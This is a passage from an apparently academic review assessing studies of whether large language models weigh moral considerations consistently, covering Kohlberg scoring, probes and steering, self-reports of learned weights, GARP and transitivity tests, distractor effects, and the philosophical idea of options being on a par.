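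The models' responses were classified using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. At Stages 1 and 2, people reason about punishment and self-interest. At Stages 3 and 4 they appeal to social expectations and rules, and at Stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles such as universal rights. About half of human adults reason mainly at Stage 4, and roughly 20 per cent at the top two stages. Of the models' responses, 86 per cent were at the top two stages and 10 per cent at Stage 4. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

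Some models gave arguments at Stages 5 and 6 but made choices that Kasat and colleagues thought fitted Stages 3 and 4, a mismatch they call *moral decoupling*. It was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in large reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Across all the models, though, the association between arguments and choices was strong, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

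Kasat and colleagues hypothesize that these results come from *moral ventriloquism*, in which training that rewards answers people approve of teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that language normally reflects. They note that this inference is correlational and that confirming it would require evidence from inside the models. They also worry about circularity. The training rewards talk of rights and universal principles, which Kohlberg's scheme ranks highest, so high scores may show only that the training and the scheme have similar standards.

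They reply with a partial control, a Qwen model trained for programming, which should have had less training of this kind. They report that it used a sparser moral vocabulary and scored lower. But in their table its average stage is 5.33, higher than GPT-4o at 5.22 and the similarly sized Qwen3-32B at 5.00, so the control gives their explanation little support.

Some of the mismatch in the decoupling result may also come from assigning stages to choices. This is contestable because Kohlberg classified people's reasons, not their choices, and two people at the same stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug. The high scores are more secure, and they are a good reason not to treat elevated moral language as a sign of competence. But they don't show that the considerations in a response had no influence on the choice. Strike-out tests on the three models with the most decoupling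 would be more informative about that.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also look for moral considerations in a model's internal activity. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. A scoring model divided 100 points at each step among five moral theories, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The highest-scoring theory changed in 55 to 58 per cent of moves from one step to the next, and only about one response in six kept the same one throughout. These changes may be smaller than they sound, because the highest-scoring theory often had only about 35 points.

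Huang and colleagues then trained *linear probes* for Llama and Qwen, which are simple formulas for predicting the mix of theories from the model's internal activity. The best probes had 17 to 22 per cent less error than a prediction based only on which step the model had reached, so the internal activity carries some information about the kind of moral reasoning the model writes.

To test whether the models used this information, the researchers altered the activity, a technique called *steering*. Before steering, responses that kept to one theory were slightly more accurate than those that switched. Steering widened this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but eliminated it in Llama, where it went from 1.3 points to −0.2. Only the steered models were compressed, so compression may explain part of either change. Huang and colleagues accept that these results are not evidence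 that steering improves reasoning. The experiment also didn't test whether removing one consideration, such as a promise, changes the verdict.

Two of their other experiments bear more directly on whether written reasons support a verdict. In one, six OpenAI models agreed with the expected answers 60.8 per cent of the time when they reasoned in steps and could use any theory. Agreement was about 54 per cent when they had to use a single theory, and also when they answered without the steps. Restricting the considerations therefore changed the verdicts, but an instruction to think like a utilitarian might change them directly, without the written steps playing any part.

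In the other experiment, the researchers tried to talk Llama and Qwen out of 40 judgements, using three kinds of persuasion on each. The models changed or modified their judgement in 88 per cent of attempts when their reasoning had switched between theories, and in 68 per cent when it had not. Each judgement appears three times, but the statistical test treats all 120 attempts as independent, which overstates the evidence. Appeals to authority succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time in both groups. If an authority's opinion is almost always enough to move a model, the considerations it listed did little to keep it from changing its verdict.

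### Checking reports against known weights

Researchers could more easily judge whether a model's stated reasons are accurate if they already knew what its choices depended on. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) set up such a case in *Self-Interpretability*, using choices unrelated to morality. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each making one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing a flat. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100, for things like floor area and ceiling height, and preferred the option with the higher weighted sum.

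The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked the model in a separate conversation how heavily it weighed each feature. The table gives the correlation between the weights a model reported and the weights it used.

| Choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
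|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Versions of the models that had not learned these preferences could not guess them, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. The models also could not work out the weights by looking back at their choices, because they had made those choices in other conversations. Practicing on examples of correct reports improved the models' reports about characters and choices that were not in the examples. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best correlation found in people is about 0.80.

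This is good evidence against the claim that a model's account of its reasons must be invented afterwards. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting, because learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them. Applying the method to morality would be harder. These choices came from a weighted sum, so ceiling height always had the same weight for a given character, and Dancy would deny that a promise always has the same weight. There is also no weight to check if a list only marks honesty as "opposes". But researchers could ask a model how much a promise of frankness matters relative to hurt feelings, then check its answer against its choices across many cases.

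In an earlier study, *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) inferred an artificial agent's motive without using reports, from how much it would give up to help. They compare this to sending a charity volunteer's date to work elsewhere to find out whether the volunteer cares about the cause or is trying to impress the date.

Their agents, which learned by trial and error in a simple simulated world, collected fruit. A tall agent could reach any fruit and eat all of it. A short one could eat only yellow fruit and needed help to get it from trees. The researchers increased the cost of helping by widening a desert between the yellow fruit and the red, since the tall agent could eat nothing while crossing it. They trained three tall agents with different penalties for getting ahead of their partner:

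adjusted reward = own reward − β × (own recent reward − partner's recent reward, if positive)

The researchers set each agent's concern for others, β, at 0.75 for agent A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. As the desert widened, A went on helping more than B, and C stopped helping altogether. This matches their β values, which suggests that the method can detect differences in concern for others. But the researchers drew no conclusion about the agents' morality, because A might persist at any task, however demanding. To rule that out, they would also have to show that A gives up when a morally neutral task becomes demanding.

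The same design could help with model B, since we can't learn anything about its verdicts from its list. A tester could tell the model that the user will rate it lower for advising frankness, then gradually raise the stakes. If the model kept recommending honesty about the haircut but readily changed its advice on which font to use, that would be some evidence that the promise mattered to its verdict.

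## Whether the weights hold from case to case

A model could rely on its list every time and still give a promise great weight in one conversation and hardly any in the next. Only a series of verdicts can reveal this. If someone weighs considerations with fairly stable weights, a consideration should count for more when it is stronger, her preferences shouldn't be circular, and changes unrelated to the considerations shouldn't affect her verdict.

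A tester can check the first point by strengthening one consideration a little at a time. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar use seven steps in *Incoherent Values?*. In the haircut case, the promise of frankness might range from a casual "sure" to a solemn vow. A model that starts by recommending the lie may switch to frankness as the promise gets stronger, but it shouldn't then switch back. Seven versions with two possible verdicts allow 128 patterns of answers, and only eight of them contain no switch from frankness back to the lie. A model that answered at random would therefore pass about 6 per cent of the time.

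The hard part is writing steps that actually strengthen the consideration. Someone who swears on his mother's grave to be frank about a haircut is probably joking, so his oath may bind him less than a plain promise would.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A person's judgements of wrongness are *transitive* if, whenever they judge act A at least as wrong as B and B at least as wrong as C, they judge A at least as wrong as C. Suppose someone thinks breaking a promise is worse than hurting a friend's feelings, hurting her feelings is worse than wasting a colleague's time, and wasting his time is worse than breaking the promise. No fixed weights fit these intransitive judgements, because the promise would need a larger weight than the feelings, the feelings a larger weight than the time, and the time a larger weight than the promise.

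The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) applies the same idea to choices made within a limit, such as a fixed amount of money or time. Economists say that a choice *reveals* a preference for one option over another if the person could have chosen either within that limit. Suppose a volunteer has two hours a day, and each of her three neighbours needs the same help every day. The table shows how many hours it would take to help each neighbour.

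| Day | Ann | Ben | Carla | Whom she helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | Ann |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | Ben |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | Carla |

On Monday she helps Ann, although helping Ben would have left her an hour to spare, so she seems to put Ann ahead of Ben. On Tuesday she puts Ben ahead of Carla, and on Wednesday she puts Carla ahead of Ann. No two of these choices contradict each other, but together they form a cycle, which GARP forbids. If a chain of choices reveals that helping Ann is at least as good as helping Carla, the volunteer must never help Carla when helping Ann would have taken less time. If she had helped Ann on Wednesday, all three choices would have fitted the ranking Ann, Ben, Carla. Seror (2025) explains in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they could have come from maximising a fixed scale of value.

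GARP suits moral conflicts because people sometimes compromise between values instead of choosing one. Guzmán and colleagues (2022) asked people for their intuitive judgements about a war in which sacrificing civilians would save soldiers, and varied what was at stake. Many participants chose compromises that partly satisfied both concerns, and their judgements satisfied GARP. People can apparently weigh values consistently without first writing them down. If so, a model might list moral considerations well without weighing them consistently, or the reverse.

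### GARP and transitivity tests on models

In October 2024, Seror, an economist at Aix-Marseille University, ran a GARP test on 39 language models. The models rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth if this prevents emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk to save many lives. Each model first answered once freely, then went through 160 rounds of choosing one of 100 sets of ratings. Every set met a budget constraint. In one round, the five ratings had to add up to 12, with the rating for withholding the truth counted twice. Agreeing more with one statement therefore meant agreeing less with others.

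Seror compared each model's consistency with that of 1,000 simulated respondents who chose at random from the same sets. Seven models were more consistent than about 95 per cent of them, and two of those seven were more consistent than about 99 per cent. If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would have reached the 95 per cent mark, so some of the seven probably have a pattern in their choices, but it is harder to be sure which ones. The seven include Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that had disagreed as strongly as possible with all five statements when it could answer freely.

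Beating random choice is also a weak test of consistency. For at least one of the seven models, the contradictions disappeared only when a choice counted as preferred just to alternatives that cost at most a third as much. Seror points out that the low scores probably understate the models' consistency, because the 100 sets on offer may not have included the one a model would have chosen over all others. But the scores could also overstate it. The seven models' estimated ideal ratings were all close to the middle of the scale, between 2.2 and 3.06, and a program that always picked the ratings nearest the middle would do well on this test without comparing honesty with anything. Seror also warns that the consistency may be mimicry of moral talk.

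A more recent paper, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested whether five models' moral choices were transitive. The researchers took seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the basic kinds of moral concern. The principles were authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for people's feelings and care for their physical well-being. Using existing one-sentence descriptions of people violating each principle, the researchers asked each model which violation was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. They repeated this with six sets of descriptions, ranging from the most severe to the least, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability that a model gave to each answer, so they didn't need to ask the same question many times.

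| Pattern | Requirement | Sets that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| One loose ranking | the model follows a single ranking at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One firm ranking | it does so at least nine times in ten | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | its choices could come from drawing one of several rankings at random | 13 of 60 |

The third pattern matters because a model may reflect the views of many people. A public could be split evenly among three rankings, from most to least important: care, fairness, loyalty; fairness, loyalty, care; and loyalty, care, fairness. Two thirds of people would then put care above fairness, two thirds fairness above loyalty, and two thirds loyalty above care. A model that matched the majority on each pair would look circular, though no individual's ranking is. The published counts for each model imply that a mixture of this kind could account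 for at most eight of the 24 sets that fitted no single ranking.

The result of 36 out of 60 is better than it sounds, although Wasson and colleagues present these results as bad news for models. There are 5,040 ways to rank seven principles and more than two million ways to answer 21 questions with two options each, so a model that chose at random for every pair would produce a complete ranking about once in 400 attempts. Most of these models were therefore fairly orderly in their choices, and GPT-5.2 was very orderly, fitting a loose ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a firm one in six.

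However, swapping which description came first produced a different ranking, or different violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This figure may overstate the instability, because two rankings count as different even if only two neighbouring principles change places. But some of the changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, physically harming someone went from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad when the researchers reversed the pairs. The paper acknowledges that people show order effects too, but it is hard to think of a moral reason why the order of the descriptions should change the ranking.

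When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, as most people ranked them in an earlier study by Regenwetter and colleagues. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. For example, suppose a model calls a physical injury worse than a betrayal with a probability of 0.9 when the injury comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, which looks like a mild, steady preference that the model doesn't have in either order.

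Wasson and colleagues conclude that if no ranking fits a model's choices, nobody should credit it with weighing moral values. This goes too far if some reasons are contrastive, as respect for the choice of the patient who refuses an antibiotic seemed to be, because careful comparisons of three options two at a time might then form a circle. The test also covers less than the paper's title suggests. Each set represents each principle with a single sentence, so the models ranked seven particular acts, and rankings that differ between sets may be a sensible response to different acts. The researchers leave that question to moral experts. They also had to switch off the models' reasoning, because they needed the probability of the first word, and they don't know whether reasoning would have made the choices more orderly.

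The number of options can also affect how a model weighs moral concerns. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to help write 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible acts expressing different moral concerns. They presented the acts to models one at a time, in pairs, in threes and all together. GPT-4o rarely chose the act expressing sanctity when there were alternatives, but often agreed with it when it was the only option. Llama 3 70B often chose the act expressing authority from among many, but tended to reject it when it was presented alone.

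Neither pattern has to be inconsistent, although Jotautaitė and colleagues treat both that way. A person can approve of an act and still prefer five others to it, or pick the best of six acts when she would rather do none of them. It would be stronger evidence of inconsistency if a model preferred care to fairness when those were the only two options, but fairness to care once loyalty was added.

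### Changes that shouldn't matter

Researchers can test what Lazar calls robustness by stating the relevant facts plainly, instead of burying them as Kilov and colleagues did, and seeing whether something irrelevant changes the verdict.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) builds on experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls seemed to make shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower seemed to make people less helpful. The researchers collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They put each story before a moral question and added the word "Later" between the two when the question was about what to do.

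The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, in cases with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories made it, on average, more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the act that followed the moral rule. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered this likelihood, so part of the drop must come from having any story at all. The stories averaged 941 characters and the dilemmas were only a few sentences long, which may have made the dilemma easy to overlook. The other small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, also judged more harshly or behaved worse after unpleasant stories, while most of the effects on GPT-4.1 were not statistically significant. Pictures moved the average by less than two points.

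To keep the stories irrelevant to the dilemmas, Shaw and colleagues removed extreme ones, such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from an ordinary duty. They accept that they can't guarantee the rest are irrelevant for every purpose. A particularist would go further, since on a holist view of reasons nobody can rule out in advance that a foul smell bears on some duty, as it might if the smell were gas. But an ordinary bad smell in the morning is no reason to leave an injured person in the road that afternoon, and because the researchers paired every story with every dilemma, a few accidental connections could hardly produce an average shift of 30 points.

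Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect in the clear cases but didn't remove it. In one example, Qwen3 4B read about a messy roommate and reasoned that the user might therefore be in a bad mood. The model seems to have been predicting what somebody in that position would do rather than judging what they should do. If this is common, some of the instability comes from models answering the wrong question, not from shifting weights. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger for two of them.

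*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used longer and more natural cases, taken from 2,939 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the blame lay with the writer, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts in various ways. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed only the instructions.

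| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the same question again | 8.3% |
| A small detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| One remark meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict, not after it | 22.8% |
| Instructions given separately from the post | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all | 55.0% |

Changing small details in a post affected the models' answers no more than asking the same question twice did. This fits poorly with the idea that any stray word can change their answers. The result held even though one edit removed the writer's height, age and weight from a post about body image, where those details were probably relevant.

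Point of view had a much bigger effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think models treat the way a person tells a story as evidence about what happened. A reader might reasonably do the same, since a one-sided account of a quarrel deserves more suspicion than a neutral report. The researchers concede that the rewriting can subtly alter the impression of who was responsible, what they intended and how close the people are. The wording of the question and the possible answers also changed with the story. So the 24.3 per cent combines real instability with reasonable responses to a slightly different case, and the figure doesn't show how much there is of each.

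It is even harder to call the swaying remarks irrelevant. One was the admission "this isn't the first time", which is plainly new evidence. Another was "I don't think I did anything wrong here". In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. When this remark replaced his closing question about whether he was to blame, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. His conduct was the same in both versions, but in the second he no longer wondered whether he had hurt her, and some people would hold that against him.

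Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's comparison of verdict-first and explanation-first answers avoids this difficulty. The post is the same in both conditions, so even a particularist can't find a morally relevant difference between them. A model that gives its verdict first can't use the explanation to reach it. On the larger sample, models blamed one party alone 71 per cent of the time when they gave the verdict first and 67 per cent when they explained first. Samway and colleagues also found that order affected verdicts in their dilemmas about self-driving cars. A model whose considerations had settled weights might still make more mistakes when it answered first, but it is worrying that more than a fifth of the verdicts changed.

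The researchers also say that the instructions matter more than anything else they varied, but their figures don't quite support this. The last three rows of the table come from 100 posts chosen to include equal numbers of each verdict. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. A sample with fewer of them would show more changes whatever the researchers varied. The 55 per cent is even less reliable, because without instructions many models gave only advice, and another model, which often disagreed with human readers, had to work out what verdict, if any, the advice implied.

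Models built to reason at length were not much steadier. Four of them changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts across the different instructions. In 45.8 per cent of their reasoning traces, the model rechecked its conclusion by testing it against the facts or considering another reading. When a model rechecked under all three sets of instructions, its verdicts agreed only 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent when it never rechecked. Different models tended to recheck the same posts, so the lower agreement is more likely due to the difficulty of those posts than to rechecking itself.

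### Changes that should matter

A model also needs to respond when something relevant changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took 302 dilemmas from the ambiguous half of MoralChoice, the collection on which Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido's measure of conflict. In one, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers used GPT-4o to write up to three new versions of each dilemma:

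- a *consequentialist* version, which spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, with a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life";
- an *emotional* version, which describes the suffering vividly, for example by mentioning terrified screams;
- a *relational* version, which replaces strangers with people close to the person choosing, so that the hostages are "your family".

They tested 22 models. Nearly all became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The models that kept to the rules most firmly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. The researchers also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, who also became more willing to break the rule, but for somewhat different reasons. People responded most to the relational version, with an increase of 12.2 points, and least to the consequentialist one, with an increase of 8.3. Most models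 responded most to the consequentialist version.

Sauter and Schirmer chose these features because psychologists have found that they affect human judgement, which doesn't settle whether they should. The consequentialist version is the most doubtful. In the original dilemma, killing the leader is already the only way to save the hostages, so a phrase about preventing loss of life adds no new reason unless it implies that more people would die. A model that changes its judgement because of the phrase may be counting the same consideration twice, as Kaleido's sum can. Vivid screams raise a similar worry, though they may also show how badly the hostages are suffering.

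The relational version does change the facts, but moral theories disagree about what follows. Ross would probably have said that people owe more to their families, at least out of gratitude. A strict utilitarian would say it makes no difference whose family the hostages are. Dancy could add that the same tie may count in the opposite direction elsewhere. A judge whose daughter is on trial, for example, has a reason to step aside, not to be lenient. An average over many dilemmas can't show whether a model distinguishes these cases, because the average would look much the same if the model favoured relatives everywhere.

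Sauter and Schirmer could also increase or decrease this sensitivity by altering the models' internal activity while the models answered. They suggest that a legal system might need less of it and a personal assistant more. This control is useful, but someone still has to decide how much sensitivity each case needs.

### Scoring rules and options that are on a par

A very simple program could pass all of these tests by storing a number for each type of consideration, adjusting it for strength, and adding up the numbers. Its preferences would never run in a circle, it would ignore foul smells, and it would give a promise more weight the more solemn it was. GPT-4o, for instance, learned the random weights that Plunkett and colleagues had given their invented characters. Steady weights can thus come from a learned scoring rule, with no understanding of why any of the considerations matter. Wasson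 and colleagues accept this, and describe transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for the kind of moral competence they are testing. Consistency is evidence that a model has stable weights, but it does not establish whether those weights are sensible or whether the model applies them because of what is at stake.

Inconsistency is ambiguous too, because careful people sometimes face options that nobody can rank precisely. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be *on a par*, meaning comparable even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Suppose a woman has promised to spend Saturday with her grandmother, but a friend needs help moving house that day. After thinking it over, she finds neither choice better. Then she learns that her help would also save the friend £5. If the choices had been exactly equal, the £5 would make helping the friend the better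 choice, which seems absurd. So they weren't exactly equal.

Now make her choose between these options two at a time.

| Choice | What she picks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Help the friend, or help and save her £5 | help and save £5 | it is plainly better |
| Visit the grandmother, or help the friend | help the friend | on a par, so either will do |
| Visit the grandmother, or help and save £5 | visit the grandmother | on a par, so either will do |

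She chose helping and saving £5 over helping, helping over visiting, and visiting over helping and saving £5. Her choices run in a circle, yet none of them was a mistake. The kind of ranking Wasson and colleagues looked for requires that any two options be comparable as better, worse or equal. They mention this requirement in a footnote, and Chang denies that it always holds. Wasson and colleagues also told the models to reply with a number, so a model could not answer that neither violation was worse without breaking the instructions.

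Parity could excuse a lot of the instability in these studies. If two readings of a quarrel are on a par, letting the order of the instructions decide between them is no worse than tossing a coin. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed most often when a model had already varied its answer to the unaltered post, and that verdicts blaming nobody were among the least stable. But the model should still say that the case is close, and rewriting posts in the third person made models sound more certain even as their verdicts changed.

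A tester can distinguish parity from unstable weights by making the difference between the options larger. The woman who ignores £5 should be swayed if her friend will lose the new flat unless the friend moves out of the old one today. If a model's verdict still depends on which option comes first when the difference is that large, parity is no longer a plausible explanation. Nor does parity plausibly explain the results for Llama 3.2 3B, whose largest changes came in the cases with an obvious answer.
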